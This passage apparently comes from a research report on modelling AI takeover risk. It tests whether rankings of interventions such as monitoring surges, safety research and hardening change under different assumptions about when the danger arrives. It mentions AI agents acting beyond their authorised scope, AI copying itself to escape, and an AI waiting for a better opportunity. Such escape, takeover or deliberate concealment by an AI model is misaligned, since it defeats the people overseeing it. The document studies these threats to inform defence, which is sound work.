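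The 2026 incidents in which AI agents acted outside their authorised scope are evidence about only part of the early danger. The hazard can be written as the rate of such incidents multiplied by the chance that one leads to a lasting loss of control. The incidents are evidence that the first factor is already above zero. In its August update, the AI Futures Project also judges that Anthropic and OpenAI are not yet secure against current AI agents. But an incident that people notice and contain may be weak evidence about the second factor, which could remain tiny until AI is much more capable. Many incidents are therefore compatible with a threshold that is still far off. They do make it hard to defend a test that includes no early danger, so a modeler should include at least one version in which some of the hazard falls near the start. A year without incidents would be only weak evidence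 against early danger, because an AI waiting for a better opportunity would also cause none.

### Choosing the set

A defensible set of timing assumptions includes those of informed people who disagree. In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) find that people with similar training, looking at the same data in the same organisation, often reach very different conclusions about AI timelines and risk. A team that tests only its own members' views could therefore miss serious alternatives. For each assumption, the modeler should be able to name someone who holds it for stated reasons, or explain why nobody has considered it yet.

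To build its scenarios, CFG's researchers started with 25 possible drivers of AI's future and kept nine, chosen for their relevance to decisions and their causal independence. They dropped discontinuous takeoff because they judged that it mostly acts by raising the chance of misalignment. A timing test should include it, because it is one of the assumptions most likely to reorder the levers, though leaving it out may be sensible in scenarios that policymakers have to read. The researchers also discarded some combinations of drivers as implausible or irrelevant, whereas a timing test should drop a combination only if its assumptions contradict each other.

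The modeler should first change one choice at a time from the original model, so that the cause is clear if two levers swap ranks. With two options for each of the seven choices, this takes seven alternative models. The modeler should then test combinations, because some reversals need two changes at once, as the cap and hardening showed. There are 21 pairs of changes. Testing every combination takes 128 models, which is feasible for a small simulation but probably not for a slow one. A team with limited computing time can run all the pairs and then a few larger combinations that real forecasters believe in.

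The team should finalise the list of timing assumptions before anyone sees a ranking. Otherwise it's easy to leave out an assumption that lowers a favourite lever's rank, or to keep adding assumptions until one does. The AI Futures Project's forecasters tried not to look at results while setting their parameters, and they acknowledge that they may still have favoured their existing views without meaning to. They also disclose that Lifland did see the output of a simplified model before he set some of his values. A timing test can follow the same practice with a dated list that gives the range and the reason for every assumption. If someone later thinks of an important assumption that isn't on the list, the team can still run it, as long as they label it as a late addition.

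## How is the sensitivity analysis re-run under each assumption?

A sensitivity analysis changes a model's inputs and records how much the results move. To find out whether a lever ranking depends on timing, a team repeats that analysis in every version of the model on its list of timing assumptions. It has to work the same way each time, or a change in the ranking could come from the method instead of the assumption. The procedure has seven steps:

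1. Fix the outcome. Write down the event and the period over which the simulation counts it, for example a lasting loss of control within ten years of the Automated Coder, and keep both the same in every version.
2. Set the levers to comparable strength or cost, such as the same budget or the same delay to AI development.
3. List the timing assumptions, including the original one.
4. Recalibrate. Prepare each alternative model twice, once with the original parameter values and once refitted to the original baseline risk.
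5. Run every lever, and the case with no lever, under every assumption. Use paired runs, which share the same random draws.
6. Repeat over the uncertain parameters, by drawing perhaps 1,000 sets of plausible values and running every lever on each set.
7. Store every result, with the assumption, parameter values, lever and random seed that produced it. Store failed fits too.

Each of the seven alternative models has two versions, one refitted and one not, while the original needs no refitting and has only one. Running these 15 versions with each of the three levers and with no lever, on 1,000 sets of values, takes 60,000 runs. At one second a run, a single processor finishes in about 17 hours.

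### Making the levers comparable

A lever can rank first just because the modeler changed its parameters more. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) addresses this by running each lever at three strengths. The weak version changes the parameters half as much as the medium version, and the strong version changes them one and a half times as much. The model, published by RAND, is used to study when an early lead in AI turns into lasting economic dominance, and it assumes that people keep control of the AI. A country that has fallen behind can try "full-stack denial", which restricts the leader's access to chips and infrastructure, or "ecosystem containment", which limits how widely the leader can sell its AI abroad.

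Medium denial changes five parameters and medium containment changes three, so the shared label doesn't mean equal effort. But denial ranks above containment whichever strengths are compared. In runs where AI doesn't speed up its own development, even weak denial stops the leader from reaching a hundredfold income advantage within 20 years in 30 percent of cases, compared with 19 percent for strong containment. Containment could still rank higher on results per dollar if denial costs far more.

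The team also has to decide which features of a lever stay fixed when the timetable changes. If takeoff stretches from 36 to 72 months, a 12-month monitoring surge covers a sixth of it instead of a third. Keeping the surge at 12 months makes sense if a fixed budget pays for it. Sytsma's levers start when the leader's income reaches five times the follower's, instead of on a set date. The team can use either rule, as long as it writes the rule down and applies it under every assumption.

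### Keeping the parameters or refitting them

Step 4 separates two experiments, both of which stretch the even pattern to 72 months in the invented example. The first keeps the monthly hazard at 1.9 percent, which doubles the cumulative hazard because the danger lasts twice as long. The second halves the monthly hazard, so the takeover probability with no lever stays at 50 percent.

| Lever | 36 months | 72 months, hazard kept | 72 months, refitted |
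|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | 75.0% | 50.0% |
| Monitoring surge | 43.9% | 71.9% | 47.0% |
| Safety research | 34.5% | 43.3% | 24.7% |
| Hardening | 40.5% | 64.6% | 40.5% |

With the hazard unchanged, the longer takeoff raises the probability of takeover with research from 34.5 to 43.3 percent, which makes it look bad for research. The refitted column shows that the extra time alone would have lowered the probability to 24.7 percent. The additional danger accounts for the 18.6-point difference between 24.7 and 43.3 percent.

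Holding the parameters fixed shows the full effect of the new assumption, including any change in how dangerous the world is. Refitting to the same baseline risk isolates the effect on the ranking. Both are worth doing, because people who agree on the overall risk need the refitted comparison, while people who trust the monthly figures need the one with fixed parameters. The levers rank in the same order in both columns here, but they might not in a model like Gan's, where labs respond to danger.

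The meaning of "keeping the parameters" also depends on how the modeler wrote the equations. If the hazard in the example applied per unit of capability gained instead of per month, a longer takeoff would add no danger and the two experiments would give identical results. So the team should list which numbers it held fixed and which it refitted. Gan does this for the 36-month rerun. The fixed values include the catastrophe probability under racing, the growth of compute and the number of labs. The refitted values are the productivity of safety research, the speed of capability research and the strength of the commercial contest.

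Refitting can also cancel the change a modeler wants to test. When Gan varies the share of compute that labs normally spend on safety, every result stays exactly the same because the refit adjusts the productivity of safety research to compensate. A reader could easily mistake the unchanged results for robustness.

A single baseline figure also can't determine several parameters. The racing speed in Gan's model determines only the product of the size of the commercial prize and how much a head start improves a lab's odds of winning it, so Gan has to assume the size of the prize to calculate the effect of the head start.

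Tuberculosis research shows how much the choice of target matters. *The predicted impact of tuberculosis preventive therapy* (Sumner and White, 2020) compares three models of the time between infection and illness. In one, everybody starts at high risk and later moves to low risk. In another, a minority is at high risk from the start. In the third, some people fall ill at once and the rest stay at low risk. Sumner and White adjusted the rate of infectious contacts until every model had the same number of new cases a year, then simulated ten years of preventive treatment. At 500 new cases per 100,000 people, treatment reduced new cases by 6 to 16 percent, depending on the model and its parameters.

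The third model predicted the largest reduction, partly because of how it was fitted. Infected people in this model had a higher lifetime risk of illness, so fewer contacts produced the same number of cases, and treated people were less likely to catch the disease again. When Sumner and White refitted the model to the same lifetime risk as the others, its predicted benefit fell.

An AI modeler who matches only the total catastrophe probability could be similarly surprised, and should try a second target, such as the probability of catastrophe in the first year. Both figures rest on judgment, so it makes sense to repeat the refit at a lower and a higher baseline.

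Often many sets of parameter values fit the data about equally well. *Prioritising attributes for tuberculosis preventive treatment regimens* keeps 1,000 fitted sets for each country and reports the range of their predictions. This is safer than choosing the best-fitting set and treating its values as known.

Sometimes no parameter values fit, as Gan finds for takeoff periods shorter than about 13 months. The modeler should first rule out a failure of the fitting program by starting it from several values. If there is no solution, the timing assumption and the baseline figure contradict each other within that model, and anybody who believes both has to give up one of them or change the equations. The table should include this result, because dropping the case silently would make the ranking look more robust than it is. The modeler can usually still run the version with fixed parameters.

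### Paired runs

Many simulations contain chance events, such as whether a security team notices an AI copying itself to another computer. If runs with and without a lever use different random draws, part of the difference between them is luck. Paired runs remove much of that luck by giving both runs the same draws. Buffalo, Pearson and Klein (2026), in *Realizing Common Random Numbers*, give the variance of the estimated effect over $M$ pairs:

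$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\Delta) = \frac{1}{M}\Big(\mathrm{Var}(Y^{(1)}) + \mathrm{Var}(Y^{(0)}) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(Y^{(1)}, Y^{(0)})\Big)$$

Here $Y^{(1)}$ is the result with the lever and $Y^{(0)}$ is the result without it. Independent runs have a covariance of zero. Runs that use the same random draws tend to go well or badly together, which makes the covariance positive and the estimate less noisy.

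Modelers usually pair runs by starting both from the same seed, the number from which the computer generates its sequence of random numbers. This can fail when a lever changes how many random numbers a run uses. Suppose the 50th number in the baseline run determines whether an AI escapes in March. A monitoring lever adds a check in February that uses one number, so the March escape now depends on the 51st, and every later event also moves one place down the sequence. *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (2024) reports that paired outcomes quickly lose their covariance after the first such difference.

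Buffalo and colleagues fix this by calculating each random number from the seed and a label for the event, such as "escape attempt, lab 2, March". The event then gets the same number in both runs, whatever else has happened. They also describe a test that uses a vaccine with no effect. The equivalent here is a placebo lever that makes the program run extra checks but changes nothing in the simulated world. If its results differ from the baseline, some events are getting different numbers in the two runs, though identical results don't prove that the pairing works everywhere.

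Older simulations can sometimes use a single sequence of random numbers if they handle it carefully. *An agent-based model of COVID-19 in the food industry* compares 12 interventions by resetting the random number generator to the same seed before each one and keeping its state aligned at matching points in the runs. *Adaptive Decision-Making Policies for Stochastic Electric Vehicle Routing with Time Windows* also uses matching seeds, but does not claim that this is guaranteed to reduce noise, because different routes use the random numbers in different orders. For work split between processors, *Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods* warns that batches with arbitrarily chosen seeds may overlap, and recommends separate streams of random numbers.

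Pairing works best between levers under the same timing assumption. A sudden takeover and a gradual one may have few events in common, so the modeler often has nothing to pair across models and has to compare averages instead.

### How many runs are enough?

Under the even assumption in the invented example, the catastrophe probability is 34.5 percent with research and 40.5 percent with hardening. Suppose a simulation doesn't calculate these probabilities and only returns a yes or no for each run. With $n$ independent runs per lever, the standard error of the difference is

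$$\sqrt{\frac{0.345 \times 0.655}{n} + \frac{0.405 \times 0.595}{n}}$$

With 1,000 runs per lever, the standard error is about 2.2 percentage points, so a 95 percent interval for the six-point gap is 1.8 to 10.2 points. That is probably enough to rank research first, but the size of its lead remains very uncertain. With 10,000 runs per lever, the standard error falls to about 0.7 points.

Ranking two levers reliably takes more runs when the gap between them is smaller. Hardening beats the surge by 3.4 points, and with 1,000 independent runs each, the simulation would put them in the wrong order about 6 percent of the time. A team that makes dozens of such comparisons should expect a few reversals from noise alone. For a one-point gap to be three times its standard error, the team would need about 43,000 runs per lever.

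Pairing can give similar precision with far fewer runs. Suppose each run draws in advance the cumulative hazard at which a catastrophe occurs, and every lever uses that same draw. Research and hardening then lead to different outcomes in only 6 percent of pairs, when the draw falls between their cumulative hazards. The standard error with 1,000 pairs is about 0.75 percentage points, nearly as small as with 10,000 independent runs.

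If the program already calculates the cumulative hazard $H$, the modeler should record the takeover probability, $1 - e^{-H}$, for each run instead of randomly drawing a yes or no. This removes the noise from the draw. Neither method reduces the uncertainty about which timing assumption is right.

### Tornado charts

The parameters are also uncertain, and using only their best estimates can miss a reversal in the ranking. *Structural models for policy-making* (Eisenhauer, Gabler and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with two invented policies that tie when a parameter has its estimated value of 3. At 1.76, the low end of its plausible range, the first policy scores about 6 and the second 24. At 4.23, the high end, they score about 69 and 16.

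The simplest way to look for this is to change one parameter at a time and hold the others at their central values. The results can be plotted as a tornado chart, named for its shape, which has one horizontal bar per parameter with the longest at the top. The modeler chooses what the bars measure. The table below shows the results of changing three parameters of the invented example under the even assumption. It gives both the catastrophe probability with research in use and the number of points by which research beats hardening.

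| Parameter | Values tried | Probability with research | Research's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline catastrophe probability | 25% to 75% | 16.1% to 57.2% | 3.3 to 7.5 points |
| Monthly growth of research's effect | 0.015 to 0.045 | 41.5% to 29.0% | −0.9 to 11.5 points |
| Hazard removed by hardening | 15% to 35% | 34.5% throughout | 10.0 to 1.7 points |

Varying the baseline probability changes risk by far the most of any input, but it changes research's lead over the other lever the least. Only slower research growth reverses the order of the two levers. A team testing a ranking should therefore chart how much each input changes the difference between two levers, with a separate chart for each timing assumption.

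The length of a bar also depends on the range the modeler chose. *Measured from the feed* (Coignion, Bugeau and colleagues, 2026) uses a one-at-a-time analysis to study the environmental impact of AI video generation. For greenhouse gas emissions in 2026, uncertainty about how clean the electricity is produces a spread 12 times as wide as uncertainty about the number of videos. But the analysis varies the number of videos only from 6.2 to 9.5 billion, the range of uncertainty for that year. Limiting the number of videos can still matter, because in the paper's scenarios for 2030, 4.7 times as many videos mean about 4.7 times the emissions.

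A chart of this kind also misses reversals that need two changes at once, like the one between the cap and hardening.

### Sobol indices

Sobol indices deal with this by varying all the inputs together and dividing up the variance of the result. Let $Y$ be the result and $X_i$ one uncertain input. Fix $X_i$ at some value, let everything else vary, and take the average of $Y$. Then do the same for other values of $X_i$. The first-order index is the variance of those averages as a share of the total variance:

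$$S_i = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(E[Y \mid X_i])}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

The total index adds every interaction that involves $X_i$. To calculate it, fix all the other inputs, written $X_{\sim i}$, and find how much variance $X_i$ still causes on average:

$$T_i = \frac{E[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid X_{\sim i})]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

*Global Sensitivity Analysis of Uncertain Parameters in Bayesian Networks* (2024) notes that the first-order and total indices of an input $X_i$ are equal only if its effect adds to that of the other inputs. A total index well above the first-order index therefore indicates that $X_i$ interacts with other inputs. An input with a very small total index can be fixed at any reasonable value, which saves runs.

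Tadepalli's study of self-sustaining acceleration applies this method to 200,000 draws, each with a yes-or-no outcome. Efficiency progress in AI software has a first-order index of 0.45, the growth of research staff has 0.11, and none of the other four inputs exceeds 0.02. The six indices sum to 0.61, so interactions between inputs account for the remaining 0.39.

Tadepalli doesn't list total indices, but the published figures imply one for efficiency progress. Learning every other input would remove 24 percent of the variance, so its total index is 0.76. The gap between this and its first-order index of 0.45 makes sense, because the acceleration requires AI to become more efficient and take over research tasks quickly enough. In a draw where AI doesn't take over those tasks quickly enough, fast efficiency progress makes no difference.

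The index of 0.45 measures how much uncertainty would disappear if somebody learned the true rate of efficiency progress. It doesn't measure how many accelerations a policy would prevent, whether any policy can change the rate, or what that would cost. So 0.45 alone doesn't justify putting "slow down efficiency progress" at the top of a lever ranking.

An input can account for almost none of the variance and still be a very powerful lever. Growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete has the lowest index, 0.00, partly because Tadepalli gives it a narrow range. But one of the two conditions for the acceleration is proportional to that growth, so a policy that stopped the growth altogether would prevent the acceleration in every draw.

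The indices also depend on probabilities that the modeler has to supply. *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to marginal distribution uncertainty* (2018) points out that the indices' usefulness depends on how robust they are to changes in those probabilities. This is a serious problem for timing assumptions because there is no agreed probability that danger comes late. It's usually better to calculate the indices separately under each timing assumption and use probabilities only for ordinary parameters.

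If the simulation is slow, the modeler may need a surrogate, a faster model that approximates its results. *Efficient computation of Sobol' indices for stochastic models* (2016) cautions that it is largely an open question how well a surrogate's indices reflect the original model. The modeler should at least re-run the full simulation for any close or reversed pairs of levers.

### When timing and levers interact

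An assumption can change every result without changing the ranking of the levers. Lengthening the takeoff to 72 months while keeping the hazard unchanged raised all four probabilities in the earlier table by 9 to 28 points, but the levers stayed in the same order.

An assumption can also reverse the levers' ranking while barely changing their average. In the invented example, the catastrophe probability averaged over the three levers is 38.0 percent if danger comes early, 39.6 percent if it comes evenly and 38.4 percent if it comes late. The early and late averages are close because two large changes nearly cancel. Between early and late, the surge gets 20.7 points worse and research gets 19.4 points better.

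Sobol indices can measure this if the modeler treats the lever and the timing assumption as two inputs and gives the nine results equal weight. The first-order index is 0.01 for timing and 0.16 for the lever, which leaves 0.83 for the interaction between them. Timing's total index, which includes the interaction, is 0.84, so a modeler who looked only at first-order indices would wrongly conclude that timing hardly matters.

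A large interaction can still leave the ranking unchanged. In Sytsma's model, medium denial prevents extreme dominance in 67.5 percent of cases when AI doesn't accelerate its own development and in 6.2 percent when it does. For medium containment, the figures are 14.5 and 0.6 percent. Assuming acceleration shrinks denial's lead from 53 percentage points to 5.6, but denial still ranks first. The modeler has to check the sign of the difference between each pair of levers, because sensitivity indices don't show it.

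Interactions can involve the ordinary parameters too, so steps 5 and 6 should be done together. Sumner and White found that, at 500 new cases per 100,000 people, the choice between their first two tuberculosis models accounted for 74 percent of the range of predictions with one set of parameter estimates and only 16 percent with another. Testing the models with just the second set would have suggested that structure made little difference. A timing test should therefore run every lever under every timing assumption with each set of parameter values, and store the differences between levers for each set.

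## How can one tell whether the rankings agree?

Once the team has run every lever under every timing assumption, it has one lever ranking per assumption and needs a way to compare them. The usual statistic is Kendall's tau, which the statistician Maurice Kendall introduced in 1938. It takes each pair of levers in turn and checks whether two rankings put them in the same order. With $n$ levers and no ties there are $N = n(n-1)/2$ pairs. If $D$ of those pairs are in opposite orders in the two rankings, then

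$$\tau = 1 - \frac{2D}{N}$$

A tau of 1 means the two orders are identical, and −1 means that one is the reverse of the other.

The invented example has three levers and therefore three pairs. The order is surge, hardening, research if the danger comes early, and research, hardening, surge if it comes late. All three pairs flip, so $D = 3$ and $\tau = 1 - 6/3 = -1$. The even pattern gives the same order as the late one, so $D = 0$ and $\tau = 1$ for those two.

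With only three levers, a tau of 1 can easily occur by chance. Three levers have six possible orders, so two random rankings would match one time in six. With ten levers, they would match about one time in 3.6 million.

### What tau leaves out

Tau ignores the size of the gaps. The comparison of even with late gets a perfect score, although research's lead over hardening grows from 6.0 to 15.8 points. *SL-BiLEM* (2026), an epidemic model that includes people's behaviour, has a more extreme case. Changing the baseline transmission rate by 20 percent in either direction moved the estimated effects of policies by up to 113.8 percent but left their order the same. The stable order is probably unsurprising, since the model's synthetic scenarios compare the same policy introduced on different dates, and earlier is usually better. A government that has to weigh a policy against its costs needs the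 size of the effect as well as the order. *Pearson Rank* (Gao, Bagdouri and Oard, 2016) recommends rank correlations such as tau for cases where only the order matters.

Tau also counts a swap at the bottom of the ranking the same as a swap at the top. In the three-lever example, either one lowers tau from 1 to 1/3. With more levers, a swap at the top barely changes tau. Each swapped pair lowers it by $2/N$, where $N$ is the number of pairs of levers (*On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation*, 2025), so if the best two of ten levers change places, tau is still 0.96.

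Vigna (2014), in *A Weighted Correlation Index for Rankings with Ties*, shows how misleading tau can be by ranking the roughly four million pages of English Wikipedia in several ways. Ranking by number of incoming links and ranking by PageRank, which also considers where the links come from, give top-20 lists that share 18 pages. Their tau is only 0.75 because the two methods disagree about huge numbers of obscure pages. The highest tau, 0.92, is between two methods based on the distance between pages, even though one ranks the United States first and the other ranks Kharqan Rural District first.

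Some alternatives give more weight to the top of the ranking. Vigna describes one by Iman and Conover that replaces the ranks with scores and measures agreement by the ordinary correlation between the two sets of scores. For three levers, the scores are 1.83, 0.83 and 0.33. Swapping the bottom two levers gives a correlation of 0.79, and swapping the top two gives 0.14. This measure is closer to what most people choosing a lever care about, but it still ignores the gaps between levers.

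The modeler also has to decide how small a gap counts as a tie. Under the even pattern, hardening beats the surge by 3.4 points. If any gap below five points counts as a tie, the modeler would use tau-b, a version of tau that adjusts for ties. The score between the even and late patterns would then be 0.82 instead of 1. The cutoff should go on the same dated list as the timing assumptions, because changing it can change the score.

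Tau is still useful for screening many models, though a team with only three levers can just read the table. A team with 20 levers and 128 models can use tau to find the models whose rankings differ most and then look at those closely.

### Checks that suit a decision

The simplest check is whether the same lever ranks first under every timing assumption. In the example, it doesn't. Someone who can fund only one lever may not care about the lower ranks, but someone who can fund two should check whether the same pair always ranks highest. They should also simulate the two together, because the combined effect may not follow from the separate ranks.

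The next check is the margin between each pair of levers. In this table a positive number means that the first lever of the pair has the lower catastrophe probability, in percentage points:

| Pair | Early | Even | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surge against hardening | +11.2 | −3.4 | −9.5 |
| Surge against research | +14.8 | −9.4 | −25.3 |
| Hardening against research | +3.6 | −6.0 | −15.8 |

Every row changes sign, so no pair's ranking is robust. The table also shows how much each reversal matters, which tau doesn't measure. Choosing between hardening and research matters little if the danger comes early and a lot if it comes late.

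Each margin needs an uncertainty interval. If the team runs every lever on the same 1,000 sets of parameter values, it can calculate the margin for each set and report the range that contains the middle 95 percent. It's a mistake to compare the levers' separate ranges instead. When the baseline catastrophe probability in the even case varies from 25 to 75 percent, the probability ranges from 16.1 to 57.2 percent with research and from 19.4 to 64.6 percent with hardening. These ranges overlap almost completely, even though research gives the lower probability at every baseline.

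If an interval includes zero, the simulation hasn't determined which lever is better. This doesn't mean the levers are equally good, since the interval may also include large differences in both directions.

The third check is the share of runs in which each lever is best. This takes one line of code and is easy to explain, but medical researchers have learned to be careful with it. They use network meta-analysis, which combines trials of different treatments to rank them all together, including treatments that no trial has compared directly. In an example from *Multivariate and network meta-analysis of multiple outcomes and multiple treatments*, one clot-dissolving treatment has a 51.7 percent probability of being the most effective at preventing deaths, compared with 21.5 and 18.3 percent for its nearest rivals. Yet the estimated effects of the three are similar, and the difference is unlikely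 to matter to patients.

A lever can also do well on this check because its effect is very uncertain. Suppose one lever always removes 30 percent of the hazard, while another removes 40 percent in 55 percent of the runs and nothing in the rest. The second lever is best in 55 percent of runs but removes only 22 percent on average. Similarly, in *Exercise Interventions for PTSD*, resistance exercise has the highest probability of ranking first (47.9 percent, against 40.4 for yoga), but yoga has the better average rank. The estimate for resistance exercise was particularly imprecise. *Graphical Tools for Network Meta-Analysis in STATA* advises against ranking treatments only by their probability of being best, because this can favour treatments with little evidence behind them. New and untested levers would get the same unfair advantage in a takeover simulation.

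So it makes sense to report the share of runs next to the margins, as *In water or on land?* does for treatments of back pain. The team should report the share separately for each timing assumption, because a pooled figure depends on how many runs each assumption gets.

### Switching points

The three patterns are only examples, and a reader may believe in something between them. A switching point shows that reader where the order changes. The British government asks its officials to find such points when they appraise public spending. HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026) defines a switching value as the value at which an option stops being value for money, and suggests asking what value would make the preferred option less attractive than another on the shortlist. HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026) finds the switching value by writing down the equation for the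 result, setting it to the break-even point and solving for the uncertain input. In its example, a project with an initial cost of £2 million would break even if that cost rose by 29 percent, to £2.582 million.

For the levers, let $w$ be the share of the baseline hazard that falls in months 0 to 12, with the rest in months 24 to 36. The early pattern is then $w = 1$ and the late pattern is $w = 0$. Each lever's average multiplier, the fraction of the hazard that remains, is a mixture of its early and late values:

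- Surge: $0.5w + 1(1-w) = 1 - 0.5w$
- Research: $0.8398w + 0.4088(1-w) = 0.4088 + 0.4310w$
- Hardening: $0.75$

Two levers tie when their multipliers are equal:

$$1 - 0.5w = 0.75 \;\Rightarrow\; w = 0.50$$

$$1 - 0.5w = 0.4088 + 0.4310w \;\Rightarrow\; w = \frac{0.5912}{0.9310} \approx 0.635$$

$$0.4088 + 0.4310w = 0.75 \;\Rightarrow\; w = \frac{0.3412}{0.4310} \approx 0.79$$

The total hazard has dropped out of these equations. Two people who put the baseline catastrophe probability at 10 and 90 percent therefore get the same switching points, as long as they agree about the levers. The order changes three times as more of the danger moves to the first year:

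| Share of danger in months 0–12 | First | Second | Third | Tau against late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.50 | Research | Hardening | Surge | 1 |
| 0.50 to 0.635 | Research | Surge | Hardening | 1/3 |
| 0.635 to 0.79 | Surge | Research | Hardening | −1/3 |
| Above 0.79 | Surge | Hardening | Research | −1 |

Tau falls by the same amount at each switch, but only the switch at 0.635 changes the best lever. Someone who thinks about 40 percent of the danger comes in the first year should choose research, and that remains the best choice unless their estimate is too low by more than 23 percentage points. The switch at 0.50 matters to someone choosing between the surge and hardening, perhaps because research is already fully funded. The switch at 0.79 matters to someone who has already funded the surge and is deciding what to fund next, provided the levers don't interfere with each other. A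 reader who can only place the first-year share between 0.7 and 0.9 can pick the surge but not the runner-up.

Choosing the wrong lever near a switching point does little harm. At $w = 0.6$, research beats the surge by only 1.4 points, and near the tie, moving another tenth of the danger into the first year shifts the margin by about 4 points.

The switching points are uncertain because they depend on how well the levers work. If research's effect grows by 0.045 a month instead of 0.03, research stays in first place until $w = 0.73$. If it grows by only 0.015, hardening takes first place at $w = 0.40$ and the surge takes it at 0.50. So for the three growth rates tried, research is first whenever $w$ is below 0.40, and the surge is first whenever it is above 0.73. Between those values, choosing the top lever requires an estimate of how fast research's effect grows as well as a view about timing.

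A modeler whose simulation has no simple formula can find the switching point by trial and error, which HM Treasury also accepts. The modeler runs both levers at several values of $w$, finds the two values between which the margin changes sign, and then tries values between them. Noise limits how precise the estimate can be. With 1,000 independent yes-or-no runs per lever at the tie between the surge and research, the 95 percent interval for the switching point would run from about 0.53 to 0.74, though paired runs would narrow it.

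This version of $w$ artificially leaves months 12 to 24 without any danger. If a share $v$ of the hazard falls in those months, the surge and research tie at about $w = 0.635 - 0.19v$. The switching point is now a line, which the modeler can plot on a chart of $w$ against $v$. With three or more timing inputs, a chart works less well, and it's better to give the switching point for one input at a few fixed values of the others.

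Some timing assumptions can't be varied gradually, such as whether danger begins at a threshold. A reader can still calculate how probable one version would have to be to change the choice of lever. When the simulation stops at month 36, the cap on capability leaves a catastrophe probability of 0 percent in the threshold version and 46.0 percent in the smooth version, while hardening leaves 40.5 percent in both. If $p$ is the probability of the threshold version, the two levers tie when $46.0(1-p) = 40.5$, or $p = 0.12$. Anyone who gives the threshold version more than a 12 percent chance should prefer the cap, even if they think the smooth version, where hardening does better, is much more likely.

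### A rule that can refuse to name a winner

A team may want a fixed rule for when a lever counts as the winner. *RankCert* (Kadir, 2026) tests such a rule on AI tutors. Researchers often compare tutoring methods on simulated students, and different simulations can rank different methods first even when every simulation predicts real students' answers fairly well.

Kadir uses five families of simulated students. One models whether a student has mastered a skill, one counts practice, one combines changing ability with question difficulty, one looks for patterns in past answers, and one lets teaching take effect suddenly at a threshold. The rule chooses among eight tutoring policies with equal budgets, using results from four test domains. Kadir treats each family in turn as the hidden truth and gives the rule only the other four. Each hidden family has 64 scenarios at each of four class sizes,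 from 30 to 300 students, for a total of 1,280 held-out settings.

RankCert names a policy only if all of these conditions hold:

1. The policy has the highest average result across the visible families, without a tie.
2. Its probability of being best is at least 50 percent.
3. Its regret, meaning its shortfall from the best policy, is no more than 0.05 at the 95th percentile.
4. It ranks first in at least three of the four domains.
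5. At least three of the visible families have passed a check against real students' answers.
6. It still has the highest average when any one domain is left out.
7. It still has the highest average when any one visible family is left out.

If any condition fails, the output is "Insufficient simulation evidence to select a single tutor", and nobody may replace it with a softer recommendation.

Depending on the domain, two families picked the same best policy in only 27 to 46 percent of comparisons. Bigger classes reduced the random noise within each simulation but not the disagreement between families. Similarly, extra runs in a timing test reduce random noise but not the disagreement between timing assumptions.

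RankCert behaved roughly as a cautious rule should. It named a winner in 48 of the 1,280 settings (3.75 percent), all in scenarios that Kadir had designed to have a stable order and in classes of 120 or 300. It named no winner in the scenarios with near-ties, conflict between the families, or a hidden truth unlike the visible models.

Whether RankCert's caution helps depends on the penalty for refusing to pick a policy. Kadir scores a rule by the regret of the policy it picks, or 0.01 if it picks none. RankCert's average loss was 0.0098, compared with 0.0164 for picking the winner from one simulation. But a rule that always refused would have lost 0.0100, so almost all of RankCert's advantage comes from the low penalty for refusing. Kadir reports that the advantage reverses at a penalty between 0.01 and 0.02, and the published figures put the switching point at about 0.017.

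A simpler method, which uses a single simulation and picks a policy only when that simulation produces a confident result, did about as well as RankCert. It picked a policy in 4.3 percent of settings. Its average regret when it chose was 0.0044, against 0.0046 for RankCert, a difference well within the noise. Kadir had predicted that RankCert would do better here, but reports that the results did not support this. RankCert picked the exact best policy more often (58 percent of its choices, against 29 percent), though many of both methods' misses were probably small. These results weaken the case for requiring agreement between models, at least in this benchmark.

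### What carries over to takeover models

The test of leaving out one model at a time also works with timing patterns. Averaged over the early, even and late patterns, the catastrophe probability is 34.4 percent with research, 40.5 percent with hardening and 41.1 percent with the surge, so research ranks first. Without the late pattern, the surge ranks first, at 36.6 percent compared with 39.3 percent for research. Research therefore fails the seventh condition, and the rule selects no lever. A team that had considered only the early and even patterns would have chosen the surge. If the danger then came late, the team would face a 50.0 percent chance of catastrophe (the held-out score), compared with 24.7 percent had it chosen research.

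A lever can easily pass this test by mistake if two timing patterns are nearly the same. If the team adds a near-copy of the late pattern to its list, research stays first whichever pattern is left out, and so meets that condition. Kadir checked for a mild form of this problem by giving one family extra weight, which moved the share of settings with a named winner to between 2.8 and 6.3 percent. A takeover team has to judge whether two timing assumptions are different enough to count separately.

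Kadir checked each of the five families against 82,332 answers from 760 real learners, and all five passed. Takeover models cannot be checked this way because no such record exists for takeovers, and evidence from AI incidents covers only part of the path to one. EleutherAI's *a visual explainer*, which introduces a takeover model from an AI research group, describes the model's parameters as best inferences from public data. It calls current observations "useful, but limited", and warns that a fall in misbehaviour as AI improves would be far from a guarantee of safety.

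Better data might not settle the ranking. In Kadir's benchmark, how well a model family predicted students' answers was only weakly related to how well its ranking of tutors agreed with the other families' rankings (a tau of 0.14). A takeover model could match every incident so far and still rank the levers incorrectly. Kadir's hidden truth is always another simulation, so the held-out test measures how badly a choice made with some models does in a different model, and models that share a mistake can agree on a wrong ranking.

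The thresholds also need new values. A limit of 0.05 on a scale of student outcomes doesn't help a team decide how many points of catastrophe probability to accept, and the penalty for refusing to name a winner is much harder to set when the danger continues while people wait for a better analysis. In the invented example, every lever does at least as well as no lever under all three patterns, so reading "no single winner" as advice to do nothing would be a bad mistake. A refusal is more useful if the team states the assumption that caused it, for example "research ranks first unless more than about 63 percent of the danger comes in the first year".

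## What happens in a published takeoff model when the takeoff period changes?

Gan publishes the full equations of the three-lab model and, in an appendix, tests takeoff periods of 9, 12 and 24 months in addition to the 36-month version. The levers that Gan re-ran keep their order. However, the test omits two of the ranked levers, and the published equations imply that one of them moves up a place if takeoff lasts longer than about 25 months.

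### Where the 18 months and the 75 percent come from

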